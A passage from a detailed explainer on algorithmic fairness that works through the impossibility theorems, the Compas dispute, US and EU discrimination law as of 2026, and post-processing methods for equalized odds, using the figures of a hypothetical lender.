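For group A this means x = 1 − y, and for group B it means x = 3/7 × (1 − y). The other two conditions require the same x and y in both groups, so both equations can hold only at y = 1 and x = 0, where everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With equal base rates, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears.

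Earlier we gave our lender calibrated scores of 0.80 and 0.20 in group A and 0.75 and 0.125 in group B. The average score of people who would repay is 0.68 in group A and 0.56 in group B, and the average score of people who would default is 0.32 in group A and 0.19 in group B.

Equal base rates guarantee a solution, but it may be the useless one in which everyone's score is the base rate. If people with identical features must get identical scores, deciding whether a more informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The theorem also applies to human judgement, because the proof does not depend on how anyone arrived at the scores.

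### What calibration can be combined with

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated scores can still meet a single condition on errors from equalized odds, such as equal average scores across groups among people who would repay. Their method makes the scores worse in the group where they work better. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in that group with the group's base rate, which keeps the group calibrated.

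Our lender would have to give a score of 0.50 to a random 65% of group A to bring that group's average among repayers down from 0.68 to group B's 0.56. This would widen the gap among people who would default from 13 points to 25. The lender couldn't close the gap among defaulters instead, because it would need to raise group B's average from 0.19 to 0.32, and giving everyone in group B that group's base rate raises it only to 0.30.

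Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative to their method makes fewer errors, provided that the lender can't improve its predictions for the group where they are worse. In the Compas data, they could not equalize the groups' average scores among people who did not reoffend while keeping the scores calibrated. In data on heart disease, meeting their chosen condition added few errors because the original models already came close to it. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that better data on the badly predicted group would help more than either.

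These limits apply to the scores themselves, and decisions based on the scores are less constrained. Suppose a better model sorted group B into 152 people with a score of 0.63, of whom 96 would repay, and 248 with a score of 0.10, of whom 24 would. Those scores are calibrated, up to rounding. With group A's scores unchanged, a cut-off of 0.5 for everybody gives true positive rates of 80% and false positive rates of 20% in both groups. Precision still differs by 17 points, which follows from the identity. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 exactly when such scores exist, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). So a lender may be able to have both calibrated scores for its loan officers and equal error rates in its approvals.

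### The dispute over Compas

The conflict became public through Compas, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from Broward County for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Here the "positive" decision is a higher-risk label.

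| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the gap in false positive rates and on the fact that the tool missed 48% of white reoffenders but 28% of Black reoffenders. Northpointe, the tool's developer, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*, pointing to precision, which differed by only 4 points and was slightly higher for Black defendants.

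ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly labelled Black defendants by the 1,795 who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 who had the label. The identity shows how much of the difference in false positive rates results from the different base rates. If the tool had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still 17 points below the rate for Black defendants.

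Chouldechova tried interpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that the share of higher-risk labels that were correct then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the gap in precision grew from 4 points to 10. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

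The dataset has known defects, which matter because researchers still use it to test new methods. ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year samples mistakenly kept too many people who had reoffended. This inflates the base rates and precision but does not affect the false positive rates, which involve only people who did not reoffend. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* attempts to reconstruct parts of the secret formula. It disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains and suggests that the scores may often contain computing errors.

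The outcome is also an arrest, which is an imperfect record of crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people who reoffend than white people who do, the recorded base rates differ by more than the true ones. This possibility makes the 12-point gap in base rates that causes the conflict less trustworthy, but it doesn't affect the identity, which holds for any table of outcomes.

### How large the forced gaps are

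The theorems above demand exact equality, and practitioners work with tolerances. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If their three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or people whose true outcome is positive have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For ε = 1%, f is about 0.105. Our lender's base rates differ by 0.20, so its average score among repayers would have to be nearly 0.90. But for ε = 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem places no restriction on the lender.

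A sharper answer follows from an identity that Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use to prove several of these results together. Applied to the average scores of a calibrated model, it becomes

p_A × (gap among repayers) + (1 − p_A) × (gap among defaulters) = (p_A − p_B) × (1 − d)

Here d is the difference between the average scores of people in group B who would repay and those who would default. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a useless model. For our lender, d = 0.375, so the two gaps must average 20 × 0.625 = 12.5 points. The actual gaps are 11.75 and 13.25 points. If the base rates differed by only 8 points, the average gap would be 5 points with the same d. The average gap shrinks in proportion to the difference in base rates, and also as the model gets better at distinguishing people who would repay from those who would default.

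For decisions, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity while precision and both error rates differ between groups by no more than a set tolerance. Working in steps of one percentage point, they found 3,640 combinations when these three rates had to match exactly, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Our lender is at the edge of that range.

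Some of those combinations make no one better off. Suppose our lender randomly rejected half of the 412 people it approves. True positive rates would fall to 40% and 35%, false positive rates would fall to 10% and 5%, and precision would stay at 80% and 75%. Every gap would then be exactly 5 points, so the lender would pass all three tests, but it would have refused another 162 people who would have repaid. A creditworthy applicant in group A would still be 8/7 times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Bell and colleagues observe that limits on all three rates are easier to meet when fewer people can be selected, which they attribute to the higher precision of a short list. Random rejection makes the limits easier to meet without raising precision, so a tolerance in percentage points means little unless we also know how high the rates are.

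Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for sets of people that a model could select without breaking the limits. In employment data from New York, with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, they found such sets at every size. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, with base rates of 90% and 45%, they found them only when selecting 5 to 10% of people. For a Ukrainian school exam in German, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, they found none. Their search used the true outcomes, which no lender has in advance, so it can show that a suitable selection exists but not that a model could learn to make it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, cites tests on 18 datasets to argue that impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs. That seems right when base rates differ by a few points, but much less so when they differ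 as widely as our lender's.

Calibration and predictive parity are easier to reconcile. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that have equal precision across groups and an equal share of positive outcomes among the people refused. If the scores are off by at most some amount, the gap in precision is at most twice that amount. A lender that tolerates a 5-point gap could therefore use scores that are off by up to 2.5 points.

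### Which measure matters

In The Washington Post (2016), Corbett-Davies and colleagues described the Compas dispute as a disagreement about what fairness means. On that view, the theorems mean that people have to choose between criteria, and the choice again depends on which mistakes cause harm and who acts on the scores. Someone who accepts the risk-distribution objection to error rates loses nothing by letting those rates differ between groups. The conflict is most serious for people who think two of the incompatible criteria each protect against a real wrong, as a court might think calibration and equal false positive rates do.

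The theorems also assume yes-or-no outcomes and fixed base rates, which some systems don't have. If our lender predicted how much of a loan each person would repay, gaps at different amounts could cancel out. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the impossibility then returns only under further conditions, for instance that one group's share of borrowers rises or falls steadily with the amount repaid. Base rates may not be fixed because a decision rule can change people's behaviour. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a 2020 model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to obey the law partly because of how courts will judge them. In that model, if the evidence is equally informative about both groups, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates.

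Equal base rates would remove the conflict but would not guarantee fair treatment. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' features are distributed differently, a model can pass any finite list of such criteria and still fail another. For example, a lender with equal selection rates might approve mostly long-standing customers in one group and mostly new ones in the other. Nobody would notice this without comparing how long the approved customers in each group had been with the lender.

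## Finding out what the law requires and forbids

Discrimination law limits which criterion a lender can adopt and how it can enforce one. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. An applicant can prove disparate treatment from her own case, by showing that the lender would have approved her if she had belonged to the other group. To prove disparate impact, she needs figures for everyone who applied, because the claim is about rates. A lender that tries to bring the groups' approval rates closer together may therefore treat individuals differently because of their group.

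### How a disparate impact case works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a power company that required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately and had little to do with job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this kind of liability, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991.

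A case now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum by the Justice Department's legal advisers:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

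Lending cases follow a similar pattern where disparate impact applies. An applicant from group B in our example would point to the selection rates of 28% and 50%. The lender would reply that its model predicts repayment. The applicant could then propose a model that predicts equally well and refuses fewer people in group B.

At the first step, workers must show more than a disparity. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that they must also identify the practice that causes it. This is hard when the cause is one feature among hundreds in a learned model, but Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

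### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a gap between groups' selection rates must be to suggest disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted a numerical test in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

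Our lender's ratio is 28%/50% = 0.56. To raise it to 0.8 without changing group A's approvals, the lender would have to approve 40% of group B, or 160 applicants instead of 112. It could also keep group B's approvals the same and cut group A's from 300 to 210. In the formula from Goh and colleagues, the rule corresponds to κ = 0.8. The guidelines cover employment, so a lender can use the rule only as a benchmark.

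Because the rule uses a ratio, the gap it allows in percentage points depends on the higher selection rate. When that rate is 50%, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, but when it is 10%, the rule allows only 2. The rule can also allow large differences in refusal rates. Approval rates of 95% and 80% pass, with a ratio of 0.84, even though the second group's refusal rate is four times the first's.

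Under the guidelines, a gap small enough to pass the rule can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a gap large enough to fail may not count if it involves very few people. With 160 approvals in group B, our lender would exactly meet the threshold, but the remaining gap of 10 points would be about 3.1 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, and courts often take more than two or three as a sign that chance is not the explanation. If each group instead had ten applicants, and the lender approved five in the first and three in the second, the ratio would be 0.6, but moving a single approval from the first group to the second would give each group four and remove the gap.

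An employer can also face a discrimination claim over one stage of a selection process, even if the final results don't disadvantage the group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to bring a claim. An employer that uses a model as a first screen therefore has to check the results of that screen as well as the final selections.

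The EEOC could not have made the ratio binding in any case. The agency acknowledges in its regulatory plan for 2026 that Title VII lets it issue rules with the force of law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

### When narrowing a gap is itself discrimination

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an exam that New Haven used to choose firefighters for promotion. White firefighters did better, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. To discard results for this reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and a gap in results is not enough. The Court added that before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

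The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that the threat of disparate impact suits pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that the government may not pressure private firms to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do. In its view, even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. Former EEOC leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the two prohibitions as compatible, according to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Husch Blackwell. They also object that the Office relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed. The majority in *Ricci* left the constitutional question open, so neither side can cite a ruling that settles it.

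How exposed a developer is depends on how it narrows the gap.

**Group-specific thresholds** carry the greatest risk. If our lender lowers the cut-off for group B, someone in group A whose score falls between the two cut-offs can show that she was refused the loan because of her group. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Government employment offices had been reporting test scores as percentiles within each racial group. An employer might argue that a learned model's score is not an employment-related test, but building a hiring system on that argument would be risky.

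The 1991 ban doesn't cover loans, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other attributes. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars them from considering these attributes when they evaluate creditworthiness. Pleiss and colleagues' method raises the same difficulty, because it replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in only one group.

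**Using the attribute only in training** is easier to defend. The developer uses group labels to find parameters that satisfy the rate constraint, but the finished model doesn't take those labels as input, so two applicants with identical features get the same decision whatever their group. A defender can also compare training to the test design that *Ricci* allows. An opponent can object that the developer chose the parameters for their effect on racial balance. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, that is enough to make the choice discriminatory. The model might also give applicants a higher score for a feature, such as an address, mainly because it indicates membership of group B, which would be close to setting a separate cut-off for that group.

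Case law does not clearly settle which side is right. In practice, Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so they may have no group labels to use in training.

**Choosing among equally accurate models** has the strongest legal support, because the third step of a disparate impact case calls for it. Suppose a second model makes the same decisions in group A, but in group B approves 160 people, of whom 108 would repay and 52 would default. This meets the four-fifths rule. The second model makes 64 mistakes in group B, the same number as the original, so overall accuracy stays at 81.6%.

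However, equally accurate models can differ in effectiveness. The second model adds 24 repaid loans and 24 defaults. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, switching to the second model would cost the lender as much as 120 repaid loans earn. The Office of Legal Counsel would count that cost against the alternative model.

The Office's own position is awkward when the second model is equally effective. It accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact, but it also regards a choice made to change the racial balance as discrimination. An employer that picks the second model for its smaller gap therefore avoids liability for refusing it but risks a claim of discrimination. Courts have been more permissive about neutral methods. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy against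 the charge that it aimed at racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, and the Office cites the dissent from that refusal.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies used to encourage developers to look for disparate impact. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) warned that automated systems can discriminate unlawfully and pointed employers to EEOC advice on AI and disparate impact. The EEOC later deleted guidance on the subject.

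The reversal began with Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025. The order directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer law centre NCLC.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII unconstitutional. Under its opinion, an employer facing a future claim need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection tests count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job. The applicant must prove that the practice itself, rather than outside circumstances, caused the gap, and that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost.

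The first limit is the hardest to reconcile with the statute. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court left the applicant with the burden of proving that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991 and required the employer to demonstrate business necessity. A presumption that tests are job-related returns much of the burden to the applicant. The Office draws its standard of "reasonable" practices largely from *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case.

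The DOJ memo doesn't change Title VII or stop private suits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). But it makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). If an employer finds a gap between groups, that evidence can help a plaintiff, and correcting the gap can lead to a disparate treatment claim from the other group.

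Other agencies have followed. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the three-step test in the statute but remove the accepted method for showing that an employment test is job-related. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* suggests that courts may still find the guidelines' principles persuasive.

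In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The change in credit rules affects our lender most directly. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it. The rule, which took effect on July 21, also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders could direct credit to disadvantaged groups.

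Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the CFPB's argument that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination statutes. The old rule relied on legislative history instead. NCLC replies that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes without deferring to the agency, so the bureau's reading may not prevail in a private suit.

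The law's requirements also depend on the type of loan. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will mainly affect personal loans, credit cards and car finance. Disparate impact claims over home mortgages remain available under the Fair Housing Act. If our lender makes unsecured personal loans, the CFPB no longer treats a gap between 28% and 50% as a possible violation in itself, but a mortgage lender with the same figures could still face a claim.

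### State law and private suits

Many states have their own discrimination laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, maintained in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact liability remains lawful and enforceable. They argued that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite statutes through orders or memoranda. The guidance creates no new duties, but in it they warn companies that their states intend to enforce the existing ones.

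California has applied its employment discrimination law expressly to automated systems since October 1, 2025. The rules bar employers from using these systems to discriminate, whether by intent or by effect, and require them to keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. The rules do not prescribe a test or a passing score.

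Colorado has moved the other way by replacing its 2024 AI law, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and it focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a suit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Other discrimination laws still apply in Colorado.

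*Mobley v. Workday* tests how far these laws apply to companies that supply the software. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools for screening job applicants discriminate by race, age and disability. A federal court in California found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, so the company can be liable as their "agent" (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

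In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join an age claim. It treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, as two federal appeals courts have held. The court refused to dismiss the case. In June it also let claims under California law proceed, over Workday's objection that some applicants lived elsewhere and sought jobs outside the state, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

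These rulings show that private suits can continue while federal agencies withdraw, though they do not decide whether the software discriminates. The age claim also falls outside the Office of Legal Counsel's memo, which expressly excludes the age discrimination law.

### Indirect discrimination and the EU's AI Act

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Judging necessity involves asking whether a less harmful rule would do. EU directives protect against race and sex discrimination in access to services such as loans, but against discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment.

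The EU's highest court has not set a ratio for indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In the year at issue, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified. The court thought this gap too small, on its face, to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

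Separate cut-offs may also be direct discrimination in Europe. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender whose scoring system used sex and native language. The lender had refused a man credit that he would have got if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. EU law leaves some room for positive action to help disadvantaged groups, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the European Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women in promotions.

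The AI Act adds duties for developers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment systems and most systems for scoring individuals' credit. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify which rates to compare or how large a gap is allowed.

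Checking for bias often requires data on race, health or religion, which EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception where processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not specially protected data, so a developer can use them under the ordinary data protection rules. The exception does not authorise a developer to set different cut-offs for different groups.

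The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had proposed that the duties apply, at the latest, from December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on indirect discrimination already apply.

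### Which laws name a statistic

New York City is unusual in requiring a particular calculation. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each race and sex category's selection rate by the highest category's rate, the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with our lender's figures would publish 0.56 without breaking this law.

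| Law or guideline | Statistic named | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | None | None |
| Uniform Guidelines | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb |
| Fair Housing Act | None | None |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | None | None |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection rates | None |
| California's rules on automated hiring | None | None |
| Colorado's 2026 law | None | None |
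| EU discrimination directives | None | None |
| EU AI Act | None | None |

None of these laws requires equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity or calibration. A lender that adopts one of them gains evidence about how its model treats creditworthy people, but it can still be held liable. If our lender met equalized odds by applying group A's true and false positive rates to group B, it would approve 38% of group B. The ratio of selection rates would be 0.76, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

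## Adjusting the decisions of a model already trained

A lender often already has a working model when it chooses a criterion. Post-processing keeps that model and changes only what the lender does with its output. Hardt and colleagues introduced the best-known method together with equalized odds and equal opportunity. To set it up, the lender needs the model's output, the group and the true outcome for a sample of past applicants. The lender doesn't need the applicants' other features or the training code, so it can adjust a model it bought from a supplier.

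### Which error rates the lender can reach

Suppose first that our lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions. An adjusted rule can look at the decision and the applicant's group, and it can use chance. For group A, let a₁ be the probability that the lender approves someone the model approved, and a₀ the probability that it approves someone the model refused. The original model has a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0. Since it approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and 20% of those who would default, the adjusted rates are

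true positive rate = 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀

false positive rate = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀

On a chart with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, refusing everyone gives the point (0, 0) and approving everyone gives (1, 1). In group A, copying the model gives (0.20, 0.80), and reversing all its decisions gives (0.80, 0.20). Any other choice of a₁ and a₀ is a mixture of these four rules, so the points the lender can reach in group A fill the four-sided figure with those corners. The figure is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Group B's figure has corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0.70), (1, 1) and (0.90, 0.30).

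Equalized odds requires a single point that lies in both figures. The model's present point in group A doesn't qualify, because at a false positive rate of 20% the lender can reach a true positive rate of at most 73.3% in group B. Its present point in group B doesn't qualify either, because at a false positive rate of 10% the lender can reach a true positive rate of at most 40% in group A. Giving group B the rates of group A, as we imagined when comparing the criteria, would therefore require a better model.

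Finding the best shared point is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. There are four variables, a₁ and a₀ for group A and b₁ and b₀ for group B. The expected number of mistakes among the 1,000 applicants is

420 − 180a₁ + 180a₀ − 56b₁ + 216b₀

The 420 is the number of mistakes if the lender refuses everyone. The coefficient of a₁ is −180 because the 300 people whom the model approved in group A include 240 who would repay and 60 who would default, so approving them all corrects 240 mistakes and makes 60 new ones. The lender minimises this sum subject to

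0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.7b₁ + 0.3b₀

0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀

with every variable between 0 and 1. Standard software solves programs of this size instantly, and here we can do it by hand.

### The adjustment in full

In group A, the upper edge of the figure rises from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80), gaining 4 points of true positive rate for each point of false positive rate. In group B, the edge from (0.10, 0.70) to (1, 1) gains only a third of a point. The two edges cross where

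4x = 0.7 + (x − 0.1)/3

so x = 2/11 and the true positive rate is 8/11.

No other shared point gives fewer mistakes. Across both groups, one percentage point of false positive rate is 5.8 people, and one percentage point of true positive rate is 4.2. Moving one percentage point left along A's edge would avoid 5.8 bad loans but lose 16.8 good ones. Moving one percentage point right along B's edge would add 1.4 good loans but also 5.8 bad ones.

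To reach (2/11, 8/11), the lender chooses people at random, refusing 1 in 11 of those the model approved in group A and approving 1 in 11 of those the model refused in group B. The table gives averages over many draws.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 240 | 218.2 | 84 | 87.3 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 54.5 | 28 | 50.9 |
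| Selection rate | 50% | 45.5% | 28% | 34.5% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 72.7% | 70% | 72.7% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 18.2% | 10% | 18.2% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 75% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.3% | 84% | 79.1% |

Overall accuracy falls from 81.6% to 78.0%, which is 36 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. About 27 people in group A lose a loan, and 22 of them would have repaid it. About 26 people in group B gain one, but only 3 would repay it. The other 23 would default, and a loan they can't repay is unlikely to help them. The total number of approvals hardly changes, but creditworthy people get 18 or 19 fewer loans.

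The lender closes a 10-point gap in true positive rates mainly by refusing good borrowers in group A, and the gap in false positive rates mainly by approving bad borrowers in group B. It can't do better because it can't tell from a yes-or-no decision which refused applicants came close to approval.

Enforcing equal opportunity reduces accuracy less. The lender keeps the model's decisions for group B and refuses 1 in 8 of the people in group A whom the model approved. This lowers group A's true positive rate to 70% and overall accuracy to about 79.4%. Since nobody in group B gets an additional loan, one can object that the rule only makes group A worse off.

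### Cut-offs on scores

Most models produce a score, and a lender that has kept the scores can choose more carefully. Each cut-off gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every cut-off gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The lender can reach any point on the curve by picking a cut-off, and any point on a line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between their cut-offs.

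How much chance the lender needs depends on the criterion. Under demographic parity it needs none if the scores vary smoothly. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, set out the known solution when scores are accurate probabilities. In our notation, with 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, the most accurate cut-offs are

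group A: 1/2 + t/(2 × 0.6)

group B: 1/2 − t/(2 × 0.4)

where a single number t moves both. At t = 0 everyone faces a cut-off of 0.5. At t = 0.12, group A faces 0.60 and group B faces 0.35. The lender raises t until the gap in selection rates is within its tolerance.

The cut-off moves further in the smaller group because each decision there has more effect on the gap. Refusing someone in group A with a 60% chance of repaying adds 0.2 expected mistakes and narrows the gap by 1/600. Approving someone in group B with a 35% chance adds 0.3 and narrows it by 1/400. Both changes therefore add 120 expected mistakes per unit of reduction in the gap. If one added fewer, the lender could reach the same gap with fewer expected mistakes by making more changes of that kind and fewer of the other.

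Equal opportunity also requires no randomization when the ROC curves are continuous, as Hardt and colleagues show. The lender picks a true positive rate and finds the cut-off in each group that achieves it. A simple numerical search is enough to choose the rate.

Equalized odds is harder because the groups must match on two rates, and a cut-off is only one number. Two ROC curves may meet nowhere except at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If A's curve lies above B's, the best point both groups can reach is on B's curve. The lender can use an ordinary cut-off in group B, but it has to make its predictions for group A worse on purpose. Hardt and colleagues do this with two cut-offs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random, with a fixed probability of approval, for the people in between. The safest applicants in group A are therefore always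 approved, which the adjustment based on decisions alone could not ensure. The further the shared point lies below A's curve, the further apart the two cut-offs must be, and the more applicants get a random decision.

Randomization can also be necessary under demographic parity if there are few distinct scores. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example where the only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity are approving everyone and refusing everyone, and each is wrong half the time.

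### Allowing a tolerance

With a tolerance r, the groups no longer have to share a point. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote this version as a linear program as well. Let (x_A, y_A) and (x_B, y_B) be the false and true positive rates in the two groups. For our lender the program is

minimise 300(1 − y_A) + 300x_A + 120(1 − y_B) + 280x_B

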